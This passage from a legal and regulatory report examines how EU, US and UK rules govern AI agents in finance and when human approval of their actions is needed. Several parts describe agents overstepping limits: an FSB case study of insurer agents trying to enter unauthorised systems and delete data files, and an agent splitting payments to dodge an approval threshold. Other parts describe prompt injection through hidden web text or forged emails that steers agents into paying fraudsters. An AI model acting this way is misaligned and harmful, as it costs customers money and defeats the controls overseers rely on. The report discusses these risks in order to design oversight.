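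Under the third paragraph, approval can still become compulsory in particular cases. Greater autonomy calls for stronger oversight, so a provider might conclude that its agent is safe only if a person approves certain actions, and write that requirement into the instructions for use. Deployers must legally follow those instructions, so a bank could be bound by an approval requirement that does not appear in the Act.

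Stopping an agent safely is also harder than stopping a system that only produces scores, because the agent may be halfway through a task. If a stop button halts it after it has closed a customer's old account but before it has opened the new one, the system has not stopped in a safe state.

### Which systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples for credit, insurance and health services. The text of the annex on artificialintelligenceact.eu also includes an exemption for fraud detection.

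| Field | High-risk | Outside these categories |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Assessing whether people can repay consumer loans or mortgages, including scores that an agency supplies to other firms | Detecting financial fraud, valuing collateral, extending margin credit for trading, monitoring existing loans |
| Insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance | Handling health insurance claims, designing life insurance products |
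| Health services | Judging who is eligible for public healthcare, ranking emergency calls by urgency, prioritising patients in emergency departments | Transcribing emergency calls, identifying people who need preventive care without affecting who receives it |

Under the insurance heading, an agent that sets the premium for a health policy is high-risk, but one that refuses a claim under the same policy is not. Yet the FSB gives approving health insurance claims as an example of work that suits human-in-the-loop oversight. Article 22 of the GDPR could still restrict the agent's refusal, especially as it would involve health data.

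Some tools fall within a listed use but are not classed as high-risk because they do only a narrow task. The Commission's examples include software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, provided the official must review the relevant information in the reports. General-purpose agents are less able to use this exemption. The law firm William Fry reports in *High risk AI in financial services* that, under the Commission's guidelines, a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its intended functions is. If a bank's AI office assistant also assesses borrowers, the high-risk rules could apply to all its work.

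Under a separate part of the Act, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it. The July 2026 amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection.

### What deployers must do, and from when

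The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A bank or hospital that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, report serious incidents and, in most cases, keep logs for at least six months. Employers must tell staff before using such a system at work, and deployers must tell anyone about whom the system makes or helps to make a decision. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with existing governance rules under financial services law.

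None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. A European bank that makes a clerk approve its agent's refusals in 2026 may be doing so because of the GDPR, its supervisor or its own caution, but Article 14 does not yet require this.

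### A refused loan, with and without a clerk

Suppose a woman in Lyon applies online for a €6,000 loan. The bank's AI agent fetches her credit file, reads three months of bank statements, estimates how likely she is to repay and sends her a refusal four minutes later.

After some complaints, the bank changes the process. The agent now places each refusal in a queue, where a clerk sees the applicant's name, the estimate and the word "refuse". The clerk confirms 400 refusals in a working day of seven and a half hours, a little over a minute for each, and has not changed one since the spring.

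| Law | The agent refuses alone | The clerk confirms every refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The bank needs an exception. It must explain the refusal and, under the contract or consent exception, offer human intervention and a way to contest it | Very probably the same |
| UK law, if the bank and applicant were British | Lawful with ordinary data, if the bank provides the four safeguards | Very probably the same, since the clerk's involvement is not meaningful |
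| AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | The system is high-risk. The bank needs competent overseers, monitoring and logs, and must inform the applicant | The same, and the clerk counts as an overseer only with the required training, authority and support |

The SCHUFA ruling is the main reason the clerk makes so little difference. If the bank refuses in almost every case where the agent recommends it, the agent's output plays the same determining role as OQ's score. The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, and the judges were partly concerned that neither would explain the score. When a bank runs its own agent, the applicant can ask the bank directly for an explanation.

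But the bank also has to show that its decision was not solely automated. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities say that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines are not binding, although the CJEU relied on them for a different point in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

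If the clerk always agrees with the agent, that would be awkward for the bank even if the agent is always right, because the CJEU relied on how often lenders followed SCHUFA's score and did not ask whether the score was accurate. Agreement does not prove that a reviewer is idle, and it would take experiments to find out how many errors reviewers catch. The bank would have a stronger case if it showed that the clerk reads the statements, can ask the applicant for more information, has time to do both and sometimes grants a loan that the agent would have refused. Article 22 would then probably not apply to the refusal, but the AI Act's duties would, because the agent would still be assessing whether someone can repay.

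An EU bank has more to gain than a UK bank from having a clerk nominally approve automated lending decisions. If the clerk's involvement passed as meaningful, the UK bank would not have to provide four safeguards, some of which it may want to offer anyway. The EU bank would avoid a prohibition on solely automated decisions and would not have to argue that automation is necessary for a contract.

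## What may an AI agent do under US financial rules?

What an AI agent may do in American finance depends on the activity, because separate rules govern brokers, banks, lenders and payments, most of them older than generative AI. US federal law has no general equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22. Only a few of the financial rules require a person to approve each act, while the rest require the firm to control the activity and answer for the result. In their recent statements about AI agents, the agencies leave firms to decide where they need a person.

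### Brokers and the duty to supervise

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each brokerage firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. According to FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, the firm must also tailor that system to its business. It must have written procedures and make registered principals (managers with a supervisory qualification) responsible for each type of business. A bad trade doesn't by itself breach this standard, but giving an agent access to customer accounts without deciding who will check its work can, even before any customer loses money.

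The rule comes closest to universal human review in requiring a registered principal to review transactions and sign off on them in writing. But FINRA lets firms base this review on risk, so the principal need not examine every trade in detail, and the review can take place after the trade.

The rule requires a firm to supervise the staff who set up an agent and the business the agent carries out, although the agent itself is not one of the "associated persons" whom the firm must supervise. FINRA treats conventional trading algorithms in a similar way. Since 2017 the person mainly responsible for designing an equity trading algorithm has had to pass an exam and register as a securities trader, but does not have to approve the orders that the algorithm sends.

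In the oversight report, FINRA lists agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval" among the risks of the technology, but it does not appear to prohibit them. It then suggests what firms "may wish to consider", including how to track an agent's actions, how to restrict them, and "where" to have a human in the loop. The word "where" suggests that FINRA does not expect a person to approve every act.

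FINRA also uses "human-in-the-loop" more loosely than the FSB does. In its advice on monitoring generative AI, the term covers regular checks of the model's outputs for errors or bias, which staff could do after the firm has used the outputs. A firm that takes the term to mean approval before use may be following a stricter practice than FINRA described.

Ruppert's January 2026 post lists the kinds of agent that firms are beginning to explore. Some investigate possible fraud or watch for market manipulation and money laundering. Others analyse market conditions, devise trading strategies and execute the trades, with "varying levels of human oversight". Ruppert neither endorses nor condemns these trading agents, but a regulator would be unlikely to describe them this way if it thought them unlawful. Trading agents are far from typical, since FINRA found that firms use generative AI most often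 to summarise documents and extract information from them.

A few FINRA rules require a person's approval. Under Rule 2210, a registered principal must usually approve a communication before the firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within a 30-day period. An agent could write a marketing email to 500 customers, but a principal would have to approve the text before it was sent. If the agent wrote separate replies to individual customers, the firm could generally supervise them by reviewing a sample. Under Rule 3260, when a broker has discretion to trade in a customer's account, the firm must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing, but it can do so after the order is placed.

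### Banks and the guidance that leaves agents out

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued the guidance under which American banks managed their statistical models for the next fifteen years. The guidance, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, called for independent validation of models and for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough knowledge and standing to get a model changed.

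On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the revisions as principles-based and more flexible for banks. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and OCC officials state that banks will not face supervisory criticism for non-compliance.

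The new guidance covers complex methods that turn data into quantitative estimates using statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies planned to request information on how banks use these systems before deciding what else to do.

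The guidance can therefore apply to only part of a lending process. If an agent collects an applicant's payslips, passes the figures to a statistical scoring model and drafts a decision, the guidance covers the model but not the agent. A bank could fully validate the model without discovering that the agent sometimes sends it the wrong applicant's income.

The guidance leaves out agents, so it neither permits nor forbids them, and a bank's general duties still apply when it uses one. Banks must operate safely and soundly, with internal controls that suit their size and activities, and the OCC can take enforcement action against unsafe or unsound practices. Anti-money-laundering law requires each bank to name a compliance officer. Consumer protection and record-keeping laws apply whether a clerk or an agent does the work. The agencies' non-binding 2023 guidance on suppliers applies when a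 bank buys its agent from another company.

None of this establishes who at a bank should be responsible for a particular agent. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, suggests testing whether the bank could name the individual accountable for each agent in its critical processes without making a phone call first. No US banking rule sets that test in those words, but a bank that failed it would struggle to show an examiner that its internal controls covered the agent.

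### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework in *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54) to help its examiners evaluate how banks use artificial intelligence. "Super Intelligence", or SI, is the term a recent executive order adopted for what federal law already called artificial intelligence. The framework covers ordinary chatbots as well as agents, although the OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems. The OCC discloses in a footnote that SI helped to prepare the document and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

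The OCC's supervisory framework has little legal force. The OCC did not intend it to create enforceable standards or even supervisory expectations, and does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). That makes it weaker than ordinary supervisory guidance. Most of its suggestions describe what a bank "may" or "could" do.

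Banks will still read the OCC's framework closely. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that it shows what examiners may consider, including the consequences of automated decisions and the degree of human oversight. An examiner cannot cite a bank for departing from the framework, but can use it to find that an agent is out of control and then rely on the bank's binding duty to operate safely.

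The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. The OCC adds that technical sophistication is a poor guide to risk. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A bank would therefore be wrong to spend months on committee review of its newest model while letting an old payment script run without limits.

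#### In the loop and on the loop

The framework defines human-in-the-loop much as the FSB does, but its definition of human-on-the-loop is stricter. Morrison Foerster summarises it as "active monitoring with authority and practical ability to intervene", whereas the FSB's definition allows for nobody watching between alerts. "Active" suggests more attention than that, and "practical ability" would exclude a supervisor who has a stop button but learns of a payment only after the money has gone.

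A bank may choose between the two according to the possible consequences, the agent's autonomy, how many actions it takes and whether people can reverse them. A high volume of actions can favour either choice. An agent that makes 50,000 small payments a day can repeat an error many times in a morning, but nobody could sensibly approve each payment. In that case, a limit enforced by software will probably be more effective than sending more payments to staff for approval.

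Other parts of the framework support conditional autonomy without using the term. Before deployment, a bank may document what the agent can and cannot do, who may use it, which data and systems it can reach, and which circumstances may require human review or suspension, in effect a list of approval triggers. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework also treats broad permissions as a security weakness. This supports least privilege, meaning that an agent gets only the access its task requires.

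#### Risk tiers

The OCC includes a method, which it labels illustrative, for sorting uses into risk tiers to help examiners distinguish minor uses from dangerous ones. According to Morrison Foerster, the factors a bank may weigh include the consequences of a decision, whether people can reverse it, the effect on customers, the sensitivity of the data, how well anyone can explain the result, and what the agent has permission to do. The bank may weigh them before deployment and again after any material change.

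Three invented agents at one national bank show how these factors might work:

| Agent | What raises or lowers the risk | Control that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts internal credit memos | It cannot act, and staff read the memo before using it | Sample checks for accuracy |
| Refunds overdraft fees of up to $35 | It moves money, but each error is small and the bank can absorb it | A daily cap, with a person monitoring the totals |
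| Wires the money for house purchases | One mistake could cost a customer a deposit, and recovering a wire is difficult | A person confirms the recipient before the wire goes out |

A weakness of the method is that the OCC lets a bank consider the degree of human oversight when it classifies a use. A bank could then put an agent in a lower tier because a clerk approves its work, even if that clerk is like the one who confirmed 400 loan refusals a day.

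### The state examiners' playbook

State officials had moved first, when the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, their national association, released an AI framework for state examiners on 16 September 2026. According to its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the framework covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed non-bank financial firms. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the framework contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. That share is by number of banks rather than assets, and the OCC supervises several of the largest, including JPMorgan Chase's main bank.

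| | State playbook | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 September 2026 | 4 November 2026 |
| Firms | State-chartered banks and state-licensed non-banks | National banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks |
| Contents | Questions, documents and risk tiers | Sixteen components, illustrative risk tiers and a glossary |
| Legal status | A resource for examiners | A resource for examiners, with an express statement that it creates no new expectations |

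PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) presented the states' work as a response to a lack of federal direction. The OCC partly closed that gap seven weeks later, but only for the banks it examines. State-chartered banks also have a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the OCC's framework does not apply to either agency's examiners.

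The states' wider reach matters for agents because companies outside banking also lend and transmit money. PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that state regulators are defining oversight inside financial technology companies as well as banks. Neither playbook changes the underlying law, so a small lender that received one of the state questions would still have to look elsewhere to learn whether it had broken a rule.

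Supervisors also put pressure on banks by asking questions. Three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have been asking banks about advanced AI, including whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources cited by Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. If the account is right, a bank may keep a person in an approval queue because a regulator asked a question in a meeting, even if no published text calls for one.

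### Trading orders that nobody approves

Stock markets have let software act alone for decades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees both brokers and FINRA, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 to control the risks. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name with no checks. The rule requires brokers to apply automatic limits to orders before they reach the market, but it does not require a person to approve them.

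Before an order reaches an exchange, the broker's controls must:

- block it if it would take the customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- reject it if its price or size is outside set bounds, or if it appears to duplicate another order;
- stop it if it would break a rule that applies before trading, or if the account has no authority to trade.

Surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer cannot switch them off to trade faster. The broker reviews the system regularly, and its chief executive certifies each year that the system complies with the rule. In AI oversight, this arrangement is called human-in-command.

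The rule applies however a trader decides what to buy, so an order from a generative agent has to pass the same checks as one from an older algorithm. That makes the rule the clearest US precedent for letting agents act without approval. It is a less useful precedent where software cannot easily detect a bad action. A computer can compare a trading order's price and quantity with limits in microseconds, but pension advice has no such numbers, and an agent could give terrible advice without exceeding any limit. Even in trading, the limits do not show whether a small order is part of a scheme to manipulate prices, so brokers also need surveillance.

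### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software error. The rule was already in force, but Knight had not complied with it. The SEC set out what happened in an order of October 2013:

1. In late July, Knight prepared its order-routing system for a new New York Stock Exchange programme. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
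2. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on.
3. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it knew when to stop. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, and it no longer worked.
4. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
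5. After the opening, 212 small customer orders set off millions of orders to the market. In about 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares.
6. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. It merged with a competitor the following year and paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under Rule 15c3-5.

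Human approval of customer orders would not have prevented this, because nothing was wrong with the 212 orders. The trades that followed came at roughly 1,500 a second, too fast for anyone to approve. Knight had people monitoring its positions, but their main tool raised no automatic alarm, so they had to notice problems themselves. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

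Two ordinary precautions might have saved the company: a second technician to check the installation, and a working cap on total exposure. The check requires human approval when people change the system, much like the gates that Hsu proposed. The cap works even when no one is watching. A bank that gives an agent a spending limit should therefore test whether the payment system refuses payments above that limit.

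### Reasons for a refused loan

A US lender may let an agent refuse a loan without a person's involvement, but must be able to say why the loan was refused. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the binding rule that implements it, generally give a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant did not meet a qualifying score or its internal standards.

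The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. "Too much existing debt" is a lawful reason only if debt was a principal reason. For a lender that uses an agent, meeting this requirement is as difficult as giving the explanation owed to CK in the Dun & Bradstreet case. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that the complexity of an algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The bureau can withdraw this guidance, but the duty comes from the Act and the regulation.

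If the refusal is based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant about the right to dispute errors. An American applicant might therefore receive a better explanation than the woman in Lyon, but neither Act gives the applicant a right to have a person reconsider the loan.

### When a customer's own agent pays by mistake

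The agents discussed so far belong to financial firms, but customers are also starting to use their own. US law on payment errors assumes that a person or company sends each payment. Suppose a customer gives a shopping agent access to a bank account and asks it to buy one kettle for under $80, but the agent buys eight.

The purchase is probably binding. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. The customer probably cannot make the bank pay, but may be able to return seven kettles under the shop's policy or complain to the company that supplied the agent.

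The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E protect consumers against unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if another person initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or login, unless the consumer has already told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable even if that person, such as a relative or co-worker, exceeds the authority they were given.

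Regulation E does not mention AI agents, so applying it to them takes some inference. If the agent is just a tool, the customer made the payment. If the company behind the agent made the payment, it used access the customer had given it. The customer bears the loss in both cases, although the bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

| What happens | Likely result between customer and bank |
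|---|---|
| A thief steals the customer's login and sends a payment | The bank bears most of the loss if the customer reports it promptly |
| The customer's agent buys eight kettles instead of one | The customer bears the loss |
| Text hidden on a web page makes the customer's agent pay a fraudster | Unsettled |
| The bank's own agent sends $800 when the customer asked it to send $80 | The bank made the error and must correct it |

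A customer whose card or login is stolen is liable for at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning about the theft, and at most $500 if they take longer. Customers who do not report a fraudulent transfer within 60 days of the statement showing it can lose everything taken after the 60 days. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate a reported error, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money.

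The hidden text is the hardest case. The customer could argue that the fraudster initiated the payment. The CFPB considers a transfer unauthorised if a fraudster tricks a customer into revealing a login and then uses it. The bank could reply that the fraudster never had the login, and that an agent with valid access sent the money. The case would then be more like one in which a customer is tricked into paying a fraudster directly, which Regulation E generally does not treat as unauthorised. Both arguments are reasonable, and customers who use agents are taking a risk until a court or the CFPB chooses between them.

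Credit cards offer somewhat better protection. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50 and lets the cardholder dispute a charge for goods that did not arrive as agreed. But use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority is not unauthorised, and the right to dispute non-delivery does not cover an agent's mistaken order for eight kettles if all eight arrive as agreed.

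The OCC's framework addresses only the bank's side of this problem. Morrison Foerster notes that a bank's plans for coping with failures may cover outside agents that use its channels, but the framework does not allocate losses. A bank could reduce disputes by giving a customer's agent its own login with a spending limit, which would also help show what the customer had authorised.

Businesses have less protection than consumers because Regulation E does not cover their accounts. State commercial law usually treats a payment order as the company's own if the bank accepted it in good faith after following a commercially reasonable security procedure that the company and the bank had agreed on. An agent with valid credentials will pass most such procedures. A company that lets an agent pay its suppliers would be wise to agree on a separate procedure for large payments, in which the bank waits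 for a named employee to confirm each one.

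## What do British and international financial regulators expect of AI agents?

A company that has a named employee confirm each large payment does so by choice. In June 2026 the FSB suggested similar checks to financial firms whose agents handle money, but it did not make them compulsory either. British law provides a way to punish the particular executive who failed to control the activity, which the FSB and most American rules do not. Neither the FSB nor British law has a general rule that a person must approve everything an agent does.

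### The FSB's draft and final guidance

The FSB draft of 10 June contains 12 practices, one of them on human oversight. Under that heading the FSB lists extra steps for generative and agentic AI, including three for agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money:

- one person approves any transaction above a certain value, or two people do so separately (dual authorisation);
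- the agent has no direct access to payment systems, so a person has to execute the payment;
- the firm keeps an audit trail of the agent's transactions.

The first two allow very different amounts of autonomy. Suppose an agent pays a bank's suppliers and needs approval for any payment above £10,000. It can pay a £400 invoice alone but has to wait for approval of one for £18,000. If the bank instead keeps the agent out of the payment system, a person has to send both payments. A threshold also needs a cap on the running total. Otherwise the agent could split the £18,000 into two payments of £9,000 and avoid the approval step, either because an attacker told it to or because that was the quickest way to finish the job.

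The draft also includes broader restrictions on the agent. A firm can prohibit some actions, require approval for high-risk ones and for steps outside the agent's original scope, and keep the agent away from other systems until the firm is confident the agent can use them safely. It can also give each agent its own identifier so the logs show which one acted.

Agents may need continuous monitoring, whether by people or by AI. The monitor can check, for example, whether an agent opens more customer records than its task requires. An AI monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes, so a firm would be wise to use a different model or fixed software rules. The FSB also suggests investigating staff who approve every recommendation or overrule the agent suspiciously often.

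The final version came out on 15 October. It keeps the 12 practices, which remain voluntary (DIGIT, *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services*, 2026). Under its charter, the FSB cannot create legal obligations.

The FSB took a firmer position on agents after the consultation. The Express Tribune reported that the FSB called for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and for risk-based approval triggers. The draft had listed approval checkpoints among many steps that firms take. Firms still decide which actions are risky enough to need approval, so the practical difference may be small, but a supervisor now has a good reason to ask a bank for its list of triggers.

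For that list, a firm needs triggers for types of action as well as amounts of money. DIGIT reports an FSB case study in which a large life insurer found in testing that its agents could be manipulated and could try to enter systems they were not authorised to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A £10,000 threshold would not have stopped either action.

The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry trade body, asked the FSB in July not to let the practices and case studies become prescriptive (GFMA, 2026). But law firms are already treating them as a benchmark. Skadden advised financial institutions to compare their governance with the FSB's draft and to keep a central inventory of their AI.

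The FSB dropped the "synthetic employees" advice, which told firms to adapt human resources controls to agents. Part of that advice was sensible, because an agent needs something like the login, limited access and manager that a new employee gets. But firms also control staff through pay, discipline and the threat of dismissal, none of which works on software.

### The executive who answers for the agent

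The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes use of exactly those pressures. Banks, insurers and most other financial firms need a regulator's approval before they appoint someone to a senior management role, and must write down what that person is responsible for. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can then penalise a senior manager if it proves three things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
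2. The manager was responsible for managing the activity in which this happened.
3. The manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

The Act applies to a bank's use of AI agents even though it does not mention them. Suppose a bank's agent believes a forged email about a supplier's new account number and pays £18,000 to a fraudster. One bad payment does not prove that the bank broke a rule. If the agent had been accepting such emails for four months, the bank's controls were probably inadequate, and the regulator would look up who was responsible for payments. That manager would need to show what they did beforehand: what limits they set, who tested them, which reports they read and what they did about the first complaint. They would not need to show that anyone had approved the £18,000 payment.

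The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has already punished a manager over a technology failure. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not done enough to make sure the bank's main IT supplier was ready. A manager who accepts an AI supplier's assurances about its agent without checking them would take a similar risk.

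It can be hard to tell which manager is responsible for an AI agent, because no senior role is reserved for AI. An agent that deals with loan applicants could fall under the head of lending or the head of operations. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise financial policy, published a report on whether the authorities were doing enough about AI in finance. The committee wanted the FCA to explain what it expects of senior managers. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA responded in April, according to Regulation Tomorrow. JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the Bank and the PRA also planned to make AI a supervisory priority and to ask firms more about it.

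Some existing texts do specify who is responsible. Under the PRA's guidance on model risk, a senior manager should be accountable for a bank's whole framework for managing that risk. The guidance has applied since 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model includes methods that produce qualitative outputs, so it may cover parts of an agent that the new American guidance leaves out. In trading, firms must certify that the people who approve the deployment of an algorithm are fit for the job, but, as under FINRA's registration rule, nobody has to approve individual orders.

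The FCA's conduct rules also require most employees of these firms, including junior staff, to act with due skill, care and diligence. A clerk who approves payments without looking at them could break that rule, although a manager who gave the clerk only a minute for each payment would bear more responsibility. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that officials at the Bank of England and the FSB have suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

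The regime has so far not covered payment and e-money institutions, which are among the firms most likely to let agents move money.

### The Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty, a set of binding FCA rules in force since July 2023, does cover those institutions. Under it, a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms have to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. They must also monitor the results, and the board must review them at least once a year.

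A firm owes this duty whether a clerk or an agent deals with the customer, but the duty gives a stronger reason to monitor an agent than to approve each of its actions. For example, a lender's agent might arrange repayment plans for people who have missed payments. Every plan could be lawful and every message polite, yet over six months customers who write in poor English could get plans they are less able to afford. A clerk approving plans one at a time would probably miss this pattern, but an analyst comparing groups of customers might notice it.

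As agents become more familiar, more kinds of harm are likely to count as "foreseeable". Prompt injection is now a well-known attack, so a firm could hardly argue that nobody expected a stranger's email to mislead its agent. It could still argue that it took reasonable precautions, because the duty does not require firms to prevent every loss.

The duty also requires firms to support customers properly and not put unreasonable obstacles in their way. A bank may be in breach if its AI agent keeps misunderstanding a bereaved customer who is trying to close an account and the bank offers no way to reach a person. However, no rule requires the bank to have a person handle the request from the start.

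Customers cannot sue a firm for breaking the Consumer Duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. The FCA can also take action against the firm. The duty protects retail customers, so it does not apply when an AI agent moves a bank's own money.

### The FCA's position on agents

On 24 November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agents in finance. According to *AI Agent Governance*, a blog post by the compliance software company Policy Authority, the approach relies on obligations that firms already have. Policy Authority interprets these obligations as applying in full, and says a firm needs both a written policy and evidence that its controls work. The company has an interest in a strict reading,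 but this one fits the FCA's earlier preference for applying existing rules over writing new ones for AI.

In October the FCA also published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and from programmes in which it helps firms test AI. Firms may find these examples easier to follow than principles, but they are not binding.

Existing law also determines when a technology company needs authorisation, meaning permission to carry on a regulated business. That depends much more on the service the company provides than on how autonomous its software is. Running a regulated business in the UK without authorisation or an exemption is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, and customers may be able to get out of their contracts.

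| What the technology company's agent does | Does the company need authorisation? |
|---|---|
| Works inside a bank, which offers the service as its own | Usually not, because the bank is responsible for the service |
| Explains in general terms how pensions work | Usually not |
| Tells a customer that a particular fund is worth buying | Probably, because this can be investment advice |
| Chooses and trades investments for a customer | Yes, because this is managing investments |
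| Sends payment orders to a customer's account at another firm | Yes, because this is a payment initiation service |
| Enters a customer's saved card details at a shop's checkout | Less clear |

The advice row is the difficult one for companies that make general-purpose assistants. If a user asks whether to buy a certain fund and the assistant says yes, the company could argue that it is not in the business of giving investment advice, but that argument is weaker if it advertises the assistant as a help with investing or earns a commission when users buy. Social media platforms have a related problem, because an authorised firm must normally approve any invitation to invest before someone else communicates it. That approval would be hard to arrange for an agent that writes its own invitations to users.

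### Payments ordered by a customer's agent

Whether a British bank should accept a payment order from a customer's AI agent depends largely on how the order reaches it. If the order comes through an authorised payment initiation company, the bank must generally treat it like an order from the customer. The bank can block the company only if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access. If the customer gives the agent a password, the bank may not know that an agent is involved, and the customer may have broken the account's terms.

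Payment law also limits what the agent can do alone. An anti-fraud rule unrelated to AI usually requires customers to prove who they are in two ways, for example with a password and a phone, before an online payment goes through. An agent can fill in the payment, but the customer often has to approve it on their phone.

Variable recurring payments offer a way round this. The customer confirms once and agrees to a limit on each payment and on the total for a period. An authorised company can then send payments within those limits without asking again, and the bank can enforce the limits. This is effectively conditional autonomy. British banks already support these payments between a customer's own accounts.

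The most awkward question is who pays when a fraudster deceives an AI agent. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a London security think tank, warns that regulation has not caught up with this risk. It cites a 370% rise in fraud reports to the UK's national reporting agency in which AI was identified as playing a part. That figure covers all AI-assisted fraud, so it does not show how often fraudsters deceive agents.

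UK customers start with better protection than Americans. If a fraudster sends a payment without the customer's consent, the bank must normally refund it. Since October 2024, banks have also had to reimburse most consumers who are tricked into making a bank transfer themselves, up to £85,000 per claim, unless they were grossly negligent.

Suppose that text hidden on a web page makes a customer's agent transfer £2,000 to a fraudster. The customer could say that they never consented to this payment and claim the refund for unauthorised payments. The bank could reply that the customer authorised the agent to pay. The customer could then claim under the reimbursement rules, but those rules protect consumers whom a fraudster has deceived, and the bank could argue that this customer was not deceived because they never saw the text. If the bank won both arguments, the customer would be worse off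 than someone who had read the page and been deceived themselves. A regulator could avoid this odd result by treating the deception of an agent as deception of its user, but that might encourage people to use careless agents at the banks' expense.

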